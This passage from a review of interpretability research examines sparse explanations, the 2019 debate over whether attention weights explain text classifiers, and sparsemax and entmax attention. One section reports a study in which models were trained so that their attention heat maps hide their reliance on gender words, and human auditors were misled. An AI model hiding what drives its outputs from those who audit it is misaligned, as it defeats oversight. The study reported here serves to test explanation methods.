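People took longer with longer lists and missed more of the concepts on them, but their predictions got no worse. Random guessing would have scored 25 per cent. The test used only photographs for which correct marks would have given the right answer, so every error came from failing to recognise what was in the picture. Recognition may also have fallen partly because the added concepts were less conspicuous than the first eight.

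Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using no more than 32 concepts. They base this limit on how well participants recognised concepts and how many they preferred, since prediction was equally good at all three list lengths. When told how much accuracy each list length would lose, 82 per cent of participants chose 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and 6 per cent chose 64.

A list that people like may still misdescribe the model. Ramaswamy and colleagues explained the same network twice, using two collections of labelled photographs. The concepts for "hockey arena" were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with one collection, and plaything and road with the other. The second list is shorter, but it reflects which labels the collection happened to contain.

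### A sparse last layer on a dense network

Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, come closest to testing sparsity in a real network on people. An image classifier such as ResNet-50 ends in a layer that scores each class by a weighted sum of 2,048 features, which the layers below compute. Wong and colleagues replaced this dense last layer with a sparse one and left everything below it unchanged. They used a method called the elastic net, which in its simplest form chooses the weights β that minimise

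(1/2N) · Σ (prediction error)² + λ · [α · Σ |β_i| + (1 − α)/2 · Σ β_i²]

where N is the number of examples, λ is the strength of the penalty, and α sets the balance between its two parts. The L1 part pulls on a weight equally hard however small the weight is, so it can push it all the way to zero. The pull of the squared part fades as the weight shrinks. On its own it would leave the layer dense, but it makes the fit more stable when features are correlated. Wong and colleagues fitted layers for a whole range of λ and took the sparsest one whose accuracy was within 5 per cent of the best. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, 20 to 30 features per class were enough for accuracy close to that of the dense layer (72.2 per cent compared with 74.0).

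They then asked people on Mechanical Turk to predict the model's output. Each task showed pictures of five features that the last layer used for some class, along with their weights, but not the class name. Participants chose which of three photographs best matched the features, and they were correct if the model gave that photograph the highest probability for the class. Over 1,000 tasks, they were right 63.0 per cent of the time for the sparse layer and 35.6 per cent for the dense one, compared with 33.3 per cent for guessing.

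Participants saw five features in both conditions, so they had no less to read with the sparse layer. The benefit came largely from how much of the decision those features covered. Using only the ten features with the largest weights, the sparse layer was 69.8 per cent accurate and the dense layer 58.5 per cent. Without those ten, the sparse layer's accuracy fell to 10.8 per cent, while the dense layer's was still 55.2 per cent. A short summary therefore covers nearly all of the sparse layer's decision, but for the dense layer it leaves out hundreds of small contributions that matter together. The sparse layer may also have selected clearer features. In another test, participants could identify the visual pattern behind a feature in 20 per cent more cases when the sparse layer used it.

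Both layers used the same 2,048 features and were almost equally accurate, so neither network width nor accuracy explains the difference. This is good evidence that weight sparsity can itself help people predict a model. Changing the input also gave some causal support. Wong and colleagues used a sentiment classifier's features to choose word substitutions that should reverse its classification. These worked 73 per cent of the time with the sparse layer and 52 per cent with the dense one.

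But only the last layer is sparse. A person who learns that the class "quill" depends on a feather-like texture still does not know how the network detects that texture, because the layers that detect it remain dense. Pictures of features in standard networks are also often hard to make out, so Wong and colleagues mostly show features from networks trained to resist small adversarial changes to the image.

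### Following a small model and judging whether it is right

These experiments support a distinction between following a model and judging it. A person can follow the apartment formula with arithmetic alone, but to judge it they must also know that a third bathroom adds little to a one-bedroom apartment, which is not in the formula. *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (2020) tested judgement directly by asking people to pick the more accurate of two models from explanations of the models' predictions. The number of features in the explanation had no detectable effect (estimate 0.02, 95 per cent interval −0.03 to 0.06).

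A small, visible model can still help someone who is looking for faults. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues designed their misleading apartment by reading the coefficients and noticing how much each bathroom added to the predicted price. Wong and colleagues examined a classifier of toxic comments that its developers had retrained to stop treating mentions of religion or nationality as signs of toxicity. A sparse last layer let them see that the classifier now treated such words as strong evidence that a comment was harmless. When they tested this by adding the word "christianity" to toxic comments, the classification changed in 74.4 per cent of cases with the sparse layer and in 62.2 per cent with the original dense one, so the original model had the fault too. In both studies, the investigators knew what kind of fault to look for and could test for it on new inputs. The people pricing apartments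 had a different task, and seeing the formula did not prompt them to look for its faults.

### Few human studies of sparse features or circuits

Recent experiments with people seldom isolate sparsity. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) varied how well a heat map matched the part of the input that determined the answer. *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (2026) tested algorithms that rank feeds, including one built on a neural network that identifies expressions of caring. Someone who recognises caring posts could predict much of that ranking without knowing the network's parts, so a model doesn't always need few parts to be predictable.

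Studies of sparse autoencoders have mostly evaluated tools and descriptions. In *ConceptViz* (2025), 12 students tried a program for exploring latents, and *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) observed people using a similar tool in two-hour sessions. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) asked 24 experts to interpret 12 features from descriptions in two formats. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) evaluated latents directly but did not compare them with a dense alternative. None of these four studies tested whether people understand a sparse network, or a sparse description of a network, better than an equally capable dense alternative.

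Language models now do most of this judging. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) takes its interpretability scores from SAEBench, a benchmark that applies the detection test described earlier to each latent. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) use agents to explain circuits. The agents form a hypothesis about each component, test it with a causal intervention and write an explanation. Khan and colleagues then compare the explanations with annotations for 163 components in 84 partly artificial circuits. The agents produced useful explanations with all four language models tested, though no model was best throughout. Such a benchmark can check whether an explanation is correct, but not whether it helps a person predict what the network will do or notice its mistakes.

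## Do attention weights explain a model's prediction?

Researchers were using attention weights to explain text models well before they began to trace circuits. They usually display the weights as a heat map, with each word of the input shaded according to the attention it received. In a film review that the model classifies as negative, "waste" might be dark and nearly every other word white. This looks like a sparse explanation, because a few words seem to account for the whole prediction. Several 2019 papers disputed whether they do, and any claim that sparser attention explains more has to address their objections.

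### What a heat map leaves out

The classifiers in this dispute mostly had one attention layer on top of a recurrent network, which reads a text word by word and updates a hidden state as it goes. The usual choice was an LSTM, a common type of recurrent network, run over the text in both directions. It produces a hidden state h_t for each position *t*. The attention layer gives each hidden state a score s_t, converts the scores into weights with the softmax function, and passes a weighted sum to the output layer:

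α_t = exp(s_t) / Σ_j exp(s_j)

c = Σ_t α_t · h_t

As in a transformer, the attention weights add up to one, so they are easy to read as each input's share of responsibility for the prediction. They are also part of the model's own computation, whereas many other explanations come from a separate method applied afterwards.

However, the heat map shows α_t on the word at position *t*, while the model applies it to the hidden state h_t, which also depends on the surrounding words. In "the film was not good.", the state at the full stop may summarize the whole sentence, so heavy attention to the full stop doesn't necessarily mean that the punctuation affected the prediction.

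*Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* (Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues, 2020) found that LSTM classifiers of Yelp reviews gave 28.6 per cent of their attention to punctuation, which made up 11 per cent of the tokens. It also found that the hidden states within a text tend to resemble each other. On IMDB film reviews, the average cosine similarity between a hidden state and the mean of all the states in its text was 0.69, compared with 0.08 for random directions.

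When the states are this similar, the weights make little difference to c. For example, with hidden states (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1), weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give c = (1, 0.08). Swapping the weights gives (1, −0.08), which is nearly the same vector. With the states (1, 0) and (0, 1), the same swap would change c from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.1, 0.9).

### Different attention, same prediction

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) expected that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and different weights should lead to a different prediction. They tested both properties on models trained for sentiment, news topics, reports of drug side effects, medical diagnoses, question answering and inference between sentences. Most of their results concern bidirectional LSTMs, but they also tried convolutional networks and an "average"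 model that processes each word separately.

For the first property, they compared attention with the gradient, which measures how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in a word's input, and with leave-one-out, which measures how far the output moves when the word is deleted. They used Kendall's τ, which is the share of word pairs that are in the same order in two rankings minus the share that are in opposite orders. A τ of 0.43 means that about 71 per cent of pairs are in the same order, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance.

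| Task | LSTM, gradient | LSTM, leave-one-out | No context, gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (predicted positive) | 0.43 | 0.34 | 0.68 |
| Baseball or hockey (predicted hockey) | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| Diabetes in hospital notes (predicted positive) | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Questions about CNN articles | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Puzzles that need two supporting facts | −0.02 | −0.01 | 0.68 |

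The agreement was much better in the model without context, where each hidden state is computed from a single word. This fits the view that the encoder below the attention layer causes much of the disagreement. However, the low agreement for the LSTM doesn't show which measure is wrong, and Jain and Wallace acknowledge that gradients and leave-one-out are not the ground truth.

To test the second property, they kept the hidden states fixed and changed only the weights. For each text they shuffled the weights 100 times and recorded the median change in the output. In one negative review, the model's probability of a positive label was 0.01, and shuffling typically moved it by 0.006. They then searched for the most different weights that would leave the prediction almost unchanged:

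maximise JSD(α̃, α) subject to |ŷ(α̃) − ŷ(α)| ≤ 0.01

Here α is the original attention, α̃ is the alternative, and ŷ is the predicted probability. The search allowed a change of 0.05 in question answering. JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 for identical distributions and about 0.69 for distributions with no overlap. For many texts, the search found an alternative with a JSD close to this maximum. In the negative review, the original heat map highlighted "waste" and the alternative highlighted "was", but the prediction was the same.

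If concentrated attention were more trustworthy, it should be harder to find alternative weights that leave the prediction nearly unchanged when one word has most of the weight. Jain and Wallace found only a weak trend in that direction. The clearest exception to their overall result was the diabetes task. When the model predicted diabetes, changing the attention did change the output, probably because a few words in the notes are near-certain signs of the disease.

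### Removing the most attended items

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) tested a weaker claim, that attention ranks the hidden states, rather than the original words, by their importance to the output. They set selected attention weights to zero, rescaled the others to add up to one, and reran the output layer. Their models sorted questions by topic or predicted the ratings of reviews, with five or ten possible classes. Some models attended only to words, while others attended to words within each sentence and then to the sentences.

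The highest weight usually mattered more than a random one, but often neither mattered much. In the sentence-level models with recurrent encoders, for 8 to 12 per cent of documents, removing the most attended sentence changed the decision but removing a random sentence did not. For 84 to 90 per cent, neither removal changed it. One reason may be that several sentences support the same answer. If three sentences in a question are about sport, the model can still choose "sports" when any one of them is removed.

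Serrano and Smith therefore also removed items cumulatively, starting from the top of a ranking, until the decision changed. A good ranking should require few removals. Ranking by the gradient with respect to each attention weight often required fewer than ranking by the weights themselves. In every model with an encoder, the gradient ranking required fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as it required more. Neither ranking is guaranteed to find the smallest set of items whose removal changes the decision, but if any method finds a smaller set than the attention ranking does, the attention ranking was not the best.

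In the word-level models with recurrent encoders, the decision often changed only after a large part of the text was removed. The softmax gives most of the weight to a few items, but the decision stayed the same without them and depended on many small weights lower in the ranking. So a heat map can look sparse even when the evidence behind the decision is spread across many items. The decision changed after far fewer removals when the encoder could see only two neighbours on each side, and after fewer still when there was no encoder. Without an encoder, attention ranked the items about as well as gradients did, or better.

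### Four tests in reply

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) accepted the correlation results but rejected the argument from alternative weights. They ran four tests, each of a different premise, on the binary classification tasks.

They first questioned whether these tasks can show if attention explains anything. They trained models with uniform weights, so that every hidden state counted equally, and compared their F1 scores with those of models that learned their attention weights. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of positive cases found with the share of positive answers that are right. With uniform weights, F1 fell from 0.775 to 0.706 on diabetes, but only from 0.964 to 0.960 and from 0.942 to 0.934 on the two news tasks. Shuffling the weights will naturally have little effect on a model that hardly needs attention, so they excluded both news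 tasks. This is a fair objection to the experiment, but it doesn't help someone looking at a heat map from one of the news models, which would look just as much like an explanation as a heat map from a model that needs attention.

In their second test, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained the same model from eight random starting points to see how different two sets of attention weights must be before the difference is remarkable. The weights hardly varied on short film reviews but varied a great deal on hospital notes for patients without diabetes. The large differences that Jain and Wallace's search found on those notes were therefore less surprising. But the variation also counts against the heat maps for those notes, since they depend partly on the random starting point.

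Jain and Wallace had also assumed that they could change the weights separately for each text, without changing the network that computes them. Wiegreffe and Pinter objected that the model would never produce such weights. They instead trained a complete second model, the adversary, to match the original's predictions while using different attention on all texts. For each text, its loss was

TVD(ŷ_a, ŷ_b) − λ · KL(α_a ‖ α_b)

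where the subscripts *a* and *b* stand for the adversary and the original (base) model. TVD is the difference between their predictions, KL measures how far apart their attention is, and λ sets how strongly training rewards that distance.

On IMDB reviews, one adversary reached an average JSD of 0.405 with an F1 of 0.906, compared with 0.902 for the original model. A stronger one reached 0.615 with an F1 of 0.905. On diabetes, an adversary reached a JSD of 0.409 with no loss in F1, but at 0.646 the F1 dropped to 0.690. Attention can therefore vary without lowering the F1, but less freely than the search on separate texts suggested. For a given change in predictions, that search had found much more distant weights than any trained model could.

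The last premise was that the alternative weights explain the prediction as well as the original ones. To test it, Wiegreffe and Pinter imposed frozen weights from a trained model on a simpler network that processes each word without context. If the weights mark informative words, they should help this network too. The table shows the simpler network's F1 score with four sets of weights.

| Task | Uniform | Learned by the simple network | From the original LSTM | From the adversary |
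|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.404 | 0.699 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anaemia | 0.873 | 0.920 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| Short film reviews | 0.812 | 0.817 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| IMDB reviews | 0.863 | 0.888 | 0.905 | 0.700 |

The original weights were the most useful except on the anaemia task, where the adversary's attention had stayed closer to the original. Ordinary training therefore seems to produce weights that carry information about which words matter for the task.

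It is still unclear whether the LSTM relied on those words. Its weights are computed after the network has processed the whole text, so they could encode part of its prediction, for instance by favouring positive words once it has classified a review as positive. The adversary also predicted as well as the original, even though its weights were poor guides to which words were informative. It must have got the information another way, and its heat map would have misled anyone who trusted it.

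### Models trained to mislead

The adversaries in that test had no particular words to hide. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, trained models to hide their use of specific words, as a company might before an audit. They added a penalty to the ordinary loss:

R = −λ · log(1 − total attention on the listed words)

One task was to decide from a short biography whether someone was a surgeon or another kind of physician. Pruthi and colleagues made the data heavily imbalanced by gender, so that words such as "she" and "Mr" helped the prediction. An LSTM trained normally gave these words 50.3 per cent of its attention and was 96.4 per cent accurate. With the penalty, their share fell to 0.08 per cent and the accuracy stayed the same. Without the gender words in the data, accuracy was 93.3 per cent.

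A second task gives clearer evidence because the label was the gender of the pronouns in the text. The LSTM was 63.3 per cent accurate when the pronouns were removed, but 100 per cent accurate when they were present and the penalty kept its attention to them below a millionth of one per cent. The method also worked on BERT, an early transformer, even when the penalty applied to whichever head attended most to the listed words. It failed for the smaller models on a sentiment task in which every word of the review was listed, because accuracy fell along with attention.

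Pruthi and colleagues identified two ways in which the models kept using the hidden words. The first is that a recurrent encoder copies information to neighbouring positions before the attention layer acts. When they set the remaining attention on the pronouns to zero, the LSTM still classified over 99 per cent of the biographies correctly. A model without an encoder dropped to about 50 per cent, because it could not copy the information to other positions. It relied on the second way, which was to use longer vectors for the pronouns. Each position contributes α_t · h_t, so a weight of 0.01 on a vector of length 100 adds as much as a weight of 1 on a vector of length 1.

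They also showed three graduate students 50 biographies with attention heat maps from each of three LSTMs. All three models were about 96 per cent accurate and relied on gender. The students thought gender had influenced 66 per cent of the predictions when they saw normal attention, but none when they saw manipulated attention. They still rated the manipulated heat maps 2.67 out of 4 for capturing what drove the predictions, compared with 3.00 for the normal ones. The third LSTM, trained by Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversarial method, also hid the gender words, but its heat maps scored only 1.00 because it usually put all its attention on one uninformative word.

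Three people are a very small sample, though the difference between 66 per cent and none is large. The experiment shows that little attention to a word is no evidence that the model ignores it, at least when the people who trained the model have a reason to hide its use of that word. It doesn't show that ordinary training produces deceptive attention.

### Must an explanation be the only one?

Jain and Wallace reasoned that if very different attention weights give the same prediction, nobody can say the model made that prediction because of the weights it had. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that attention offers one of several possible explanations. The average IMDB review in their data has 179 tokens, which the model reduces to a single number, and many different weightings inevitably give the same result.

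The reply is right that a good explanation need not be unique. If a review contains both "dull" and "waste", and either is enough for a negative verdict, a heat map that highlights only "waste" is incomplete but not false. The argument is less convincing when almost any weights, even shuffled ones, would give the same prediction. The heat map then describes a step in the calculation, but the particular pattern it shows made no difference to the result. One can reasonably require that changing the weights affects the prediction, and test this for each model. Wiegreffe and Pinter partly agree. They consider the test useful for anyone who wants to know how the inputs led to the output, provided the alternative weights come from a complete trained model.

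They also argue that the answer depends on whether one wants a faithful explanation or only a plausible one. If a plausible one is enough, the existence of alternatives is no objection, and the proper test is to ask people, which neither they nor Jain and Wallace did. This explains how both sides could be partly right, but it doesn't make attention a reliable tool for auditing. The students in the deception experiment found the manipulated heat maps fairly plausible, even though the maps were wrong about the one thing the students had been asked to judge.

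Mohankumar and colleagues showed that both qualities can improve together. They added a term to the training loss that made the hidden states within a text less alike. On IMDB, the hidden states' similarity to their mean fell from 0.69 to 0.08, and accuracy fell from 89.5 to 88.5 per cent. Attention then ranked the hidden states by importance more accurately, and shuffling the weights changed the predictions more. People preferred the new attention heat maps in 72.3 per cent of Yelp reviews and 62.2 per cent of sentence pairs in an inference task. The added term changed the hidden states that the weights apply to and did not reward sparser attention.

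*Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) concludes that neither side of the debate over whether attention explains predictions has definitive theoretical support. Some applied work still uses attention as an explanation but checks it. For example, *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) uses a model that attends to sentences to predict which laws apply to a case. The researchers remove the most attended sentences to see whether the prediction changes. Others have tried to make attention a better explanation, and *Order in the Court* (2021) lists sparsity among the proposed changes, along with guided training and corrections for vector length.

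### Attention as one part of a circuit

A single heat map is even harder to interpret in large transformers because they have many heads in many layers, and after the first layer each position already contains information from others. Researchers sometimes average over the heads, which can hide what any one head does. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examined why a language model sometimes uses a word it has been told not to use. Averaged attention to the forbidden word in the instruction was 0.011 when the model failed and 0.012 when it succeeded, and attention to "Do not" was 0.006 in both cases. The paper treats attention as a sign of where information is routed, not of how the model uses it.

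In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) changed attention directly in four small language models by raising the scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation before the softmax, in every head at once. Attention to these tokens rose by 16 to 24 per cent, but predictions in GPT-2 and the smaller of two LLaMA models did not improve. The larger LLaMA model may have got worse, and gains and losses roughly cancelled out in the fourth model, OPT-1.3B. Dangal and Shakya conclude that these tokens matter through what their hidden states contain. Their evidence does not fully support this, because they confirmed the rise in attention only at a distance of five tokens but tested predictions at distances of 40 to 90. Raising scores uniformly in all heads is also a poor test of what a head with a specific job does.

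Circuit research gives the attention weight a narrower role. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (2025), Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic calculate how much a feature at one position influences a feature at another through a given head. Using the matrices W_V and W_O introduced earlier, the influence is

a_s · a_t · (v_tᵀ · W_O · W_V · v_s) · A

where a_s and a_t are the activations of the source and target features, v_s and v_t are their directions, and A is the attention weight between the two positions. If A is zero, the head carries nothing directly between them. If A is large, the influence may still be negligible, because the head may copy information that has no bearing on the target feature.

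Even a correct account of what a head moved can miss the point. Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic language model, completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". An earlier analysis traced this answer to attention on the first "Sally". Kamath and colleagues call that "not a useful explanation", because it leaves open why the model attended to that word and not to another. They therefore try to explain the attention itself. Before the softmax, a head's score for a pair of positions is

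score = x_qᵀ · W_QK · x_k

where x_q is the residual stream at the position that receives the information, x_k is the stream at the position it comes from, and W_QK is a matrix of trained weights. Sparse autoencoders rewrite each stream as a sum of features, plus a bias and an error. Multiplying out the sums splits the score into one term for each pair of features, and the largest terms show what the head was responding to.

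In the "Aunt Sally" sentence, the important heads responded to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. Kamath and colleagues tested this by suppressing the "name of aunt or uncle" features at "Sally" in the score computation of only 3 to 10 per cent of the heads. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead. When they kept the attention of all other heads fixed, they could get this effect by intervening on fewer than half as many heads, which suggests that other heads otherwise compensate. In a multiple-choice question, they suppressed "correct answer" features at the right option and added them to a wrong one, and the model's choice changed.

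These interventions are stronger evidence than a heat map because they let us predict what will happen when a specific cause of the attention changes. But they cover a few chosen prompts and depend on the dictionary of features. Other methods look for the causes of attention in small subspaces. In *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, Franco and Crovella (2025) identify low-dimensional signals that earlier parts of the model write and a head reads. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* separates the space in which a head compares positions into interpretable components.

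The softmax still complicates Kamath and colleagues' method. Attention weights must sum to one, so a head may attend to "Sally" partly because something lowered the scores of the other words. The method calculates the negative terms that lower scores, but researchers have to find the important ones by hand.

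## Is sparse attention a better explanation than dense attention?

The softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero, so a prediction can depend on many small weights that hardly show on a heat map. An attention function that produces exact zeros avoids this, because a position with zero weight adds nothing to the weighted sum. But the word at that position may still affect the prediction by another route, and much of the evidence on sparse attention depends on this difference between a position's weight and its word's influence.

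### How sparsemax and entmax produce zeros

Martins and Astudillo (2016), in *From Softmax to Sparsemax*, replaced the softmax with a function that finds the weights closest to the scores z, among all lists of weights that are never negative and add up to one:

sparsemax(z) = the p that minimises Σ_i (p_i − z_i)²

The solution subtracts the same threshold τ from every score and replaces negative results with zero:

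p_i = max(z_i − τ, 0)

For the scores (1.0, 0.8, 0.1), three positive sparsemax weights would sum to 1.9 − 3τ. The weights must sum to 1, so τ would be 0.3. The third score is below 0.3, so its weight is 0. The other two weights then satisfy 1.8 − 2τ = 1, which gives τ = 0.4. The sparsemax weights are therefore (0.6, 0.4, 0), while softmax gives about (0.45, 0.37, 0.18).

Sparsemax gives a weight of zero to any score that is at least 1 below the highest, but it doesn't guarantee sparse attention. If all the scores are ten times smaller, the weights become (0.37, 0.35, 0.28), so a model can still learn dense attention by keeping its scores close together.

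Peters, Niculae and Martins (2019), in *Sparse Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, introduced a family of functions called entmax, which covers the range between the two:

p_i = max((α − 1) · z_i − τ, 0)^(1/(α − 1))

With α = 2 this is sparsemax, and as α approaches 1 it becomes the softmax. With α = 1.5 the weights in the example are about (0.53, 0.39, 0.08), so the third item still has a little weight. That weight is guaranteed to be zero only when the item's score is at least 2 below the highest.

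### Clearer heads are not always needed heads

The early case for reading sparse attention weights as explanations rested mostly on intuition. Peters, Niculae and Martins (2018), in *Interpretable Structure Induction Via Sparse Attention*, called sparsemax weights "substantially more interpretable" because irrelevant words contribute exactly zero. They appealed to the principle that simpler explanations are more plausible and showed heat maps from a model that shortens sentences. They did not test whether people understood the model better, or whether the words with zero weight were irrelevant to the model.

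In *Adaptively Sparse Transformers*, Correia, Niculae and Martins (2019) trained translation models in which each attention head learned its own α between 1 and 2. Across four language pairs, the translations were slightly better than with softmax. Some heads also had more recognisable roles. Heads that attend to the previous token gave it a median of 95.9 per cent of their attention, compared with 93.5 per cent in the softmax model. One head joined the pieces of words that the tokeniser had split. On a scale from 0 to 1 for this behaviour, the best sparse head scored 0.90, and no softmax head scored above 0.80.

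These figures describe the attention weights, not what the heads contribute to a translation. Entmax is designed to concentrate attention, so some increase is unsurprising. A head could also have a clear role without setting any weights to zero. When processing a question word, one head gave 99.5 per cent of its attention to the question mark. Its learned α was 1.05, which is almost a softmax, and the corresponding head in the softmax model reached 98.5 per cent. Correia and colleagues acknowledge that they analysed how heads behave, not why the model made its predictions.

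Baan, ter Hoeve and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Multi-Head Attention in Abstractive Summarization*, tested whether clearer heads matter more. They studied 64 heads in a transformer that summarises news articles. Sparsemax set 97 per cent of the attention weights in the encoder, the part that reads the article, to zero without making the summaries worse. Heads also specialised more in names or in particular parts of speech. With sparsemax, removing any one of nine heads significantly changed the quality of the summaries. In the softmax model, only one head had this effect, and it had been trained specifically to copy words from the article.

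So far, this favours sparse attention, but Baan and colleagues then trained both models to switch off as many heads as possible. The softmax model switched off 34 of its 64 heads and the sparsemax model 43, with little loss of quality. Most of the heads that specialised in names or parts of speech were switched off, while one that remained attended almost exclusively to the word "the". The remaining heads could adapt during this training, and the comparison involves only one model of each kind. Even so, the experiment shows that a model can learn to do without a head that has a recognisable specialism.

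### A zero on a position is not a zero on a word

Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021), in *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, tested sparse attention on three of the tasks from the 2019 dispute: long film reviews from IMDB, short film reviews, and news topics. They trained a bidirectional LSTM and a transformer with two layers and one head. To vary the sparsity, they used sparsegen, a version of sparsemax with an adjustable number λ below 1. In its simplest form, sparsegen divides the scores by 1 − λ and then applies sparsemax. With λ = 0.5, the weights in the earlier example change from (0.6, 0.4, 0) to (0.7, 0.3, 0). With λ = −1, they become about (0.52, 0.42, 0.07).

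Meister and colleagues first examined whether each hidden state mainly represents the word at its own position. They used gradients to estimate how strongly each word influenced each hidden state, and measured the spread of this influence with an entropy that is 0 if one word has all the influence and 1 if every word has the same amount. On IMDB it was 0.72 for both models with sparsemax. In a review of 179 tokens, equal influence from about 42 tokens would give the same entropy. The softmax models had similar values, 0.71 for the LSTM and 0.76 for the transformer.

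A large weight on one position may therefore reflect information from dozens of words, and a word whose position gets zero weight may still affect the output. The LSTM in the previous section is an extreme case, because it still used pronouns that received no attention.

Meister and colleagues then ranked the words and the hidden states by importance and compared each ranking with the attention weights. The table gives the agreement as Kendall's τ, with importance measured by gradients.

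| Model and task | Words, softmax | Words, sparsemax | Hidden states, softmax | Hidden states, sparsemax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, IMDB | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.77 | 0.98 |
| LSTM, news | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.78 | 0.98 |
| LSTM, short reviews | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| Transformer, IMDB | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Transformer, news | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| Transformer, short reviews | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.88 |

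With sparsemax, attention was usually a better guide to which hidden states mattered. Part of this improvement is automatic, at least in the LSTM, where a state with zero weight has no effect on the output and so has zero measured importance. For words, which are what a heat map displays, the agreement between attention and importance fell in four of six cases. When importance was measured by leaving out one word at a time, the agreement fell in three cases and rose in three.

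On IMDB, the agreement between attention and word importance also declined as λ increased. Meister and colleagues conclude that sparsity may make attention even less plausible as an explanation, perhaps because the model spreads information over different hidden states. The IMDB results support their conclusion, but the results as a whole are mixed, and are better evidence that sparsity brings no general improvement than that it does harm.

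Meister and colleagues tested whether sparse attention makes the prediction depend on fewer words, and found that importance remained widely spread at every level of sparsity. They also report negative correlations, from −0.41 to −0.94, between this spread and λ, where a higher λ means sparser attention. They interpret these correlations as showing that sparser attention spreads importance more widely, but a negative correlation would show the opposite. Either the sign or the interpretation must be wrong, so this result is hard to use.

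The models in these experiments were small text classifiers, only 128 units wide, and one of their tasks, sorting news, barely needs attention. The correlations they produced are therefore a poor guide to current language models, which have many heads in many layers. The underlying problem probably applies to these models too, because positions in the later layers of a transformer also contain information from other words.

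### Explanations as messages

Treviso and Martins (2020), in *The Explanation Game*, judged sparse attention by whether it helps someone recover the model's prediction. An explainer picks some words from a text and sends them unordered to a listener who has not seen the text. The listener guesses what the classifier predicted. The score is the share of correct guesses, which is a form of simulability.

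The classifiers were recurrent networks with softmax, entmax or sparsemax attention. With softmax, the explainer had to send a fixed number of words, the ones with the highest weights. With the other two, it could send every word with a non-zero weight. Treviso and Martins first trained a simple classifier on these messages to act as the listener. Sending every word with a non-zero sparsemax weight scored higher than sending the top softmax words on four of five tasks, by 0.2 to 3.4 percentage points. However, the messages differed in length and described different classifiers, and Treviso and Martins warn that scores are comparable only between explainers of the same classifier.

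Two human listeners also judged each of 200 IMDB reviews and 200 sentence pairs from an inference task. For each pair, they saw one sentence in full and only selected words from the other.

| Words shown | IMDB: words | IMDB: correct guesses | Inference: words | Inference: correct guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax weights | 5 | 89.3% | 4 | 72.0% |
| Highest sparsemax weights | 5 | 89.0% | 4 | 68.3% |
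| All non-zero, sparsemax | 12.8 | 87.8% | 8.0 | 72.3% |
| All non-zero, 1.5-entmax | 27.2 | 86.5% | 12.9 | 75.3% |
| Largest gradients | 5 | 73.5% | 4 | 65.8% |
| Explainer trained with a listener | 2.7 | 96.8% | 2.8 | 58.0% |

On IMDB, people did no better with sparse attention than with the five words with the highest softmax weights. In the inference task, 1.5-entmax did somewhat better than softmax but used three times as many words. Short messages evidently work well for film reviews, but they don't require sparse attention, since anyone can keep only the top five words of a softmax ranking. Unlike a fixed cutoff, sparse attention adjusts the number of words to the text without anyone having to choose it.

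In the inference task, replacing four softmax words with four sparsemax words raised the machine listener's score from 76.5 to 88.0 per cent but lowered the human score from 72.0 to 68.3. The machine was trained on these messages, so it may have learned regularities that mean nothing to people. A machine's success at this game is therefore weak evidence that people would understand more.

Even success with people only shows that the words suggest the right answer. An explainer given the prediction "positive" could send "wonderful" whenever it appears in the review, even if the classifier didn't rely on it. The explainer in the last row was trained to select words together with a machine listener, and sometimes had access to the prediction. Its results show how well such messages can succeed on IMDB with fewer than three words. Treviso and Martins therefore treat success as a measure of plausibility.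 They also argue that sparse attention is more faithful by construction, because the mechanism that selects the words is part of the classifier. But their classifiers have a recurrent encoder below the attention layer, so words with zero weight can still affect the prediction through their neighbours.

Research on images produced a similar result for plausibility, in that sparsity alone did not bring models' attention closer to people's. In *Sparse and Structured Visual Attention*, Martins, Niculae and colleagues (2020) trained models to answer questions about photographs and compared the models' attention with the regions that people chose to unblur when answering. The rank correlation was 0.33 for softmax and 0.32 for sparsemax. It rose slightly, to 0.37, when they added a penalty that encourages neighbouring regions to have the same weight, so that the model tends to select whole objects.

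### Sparse for speed and sparse for reading

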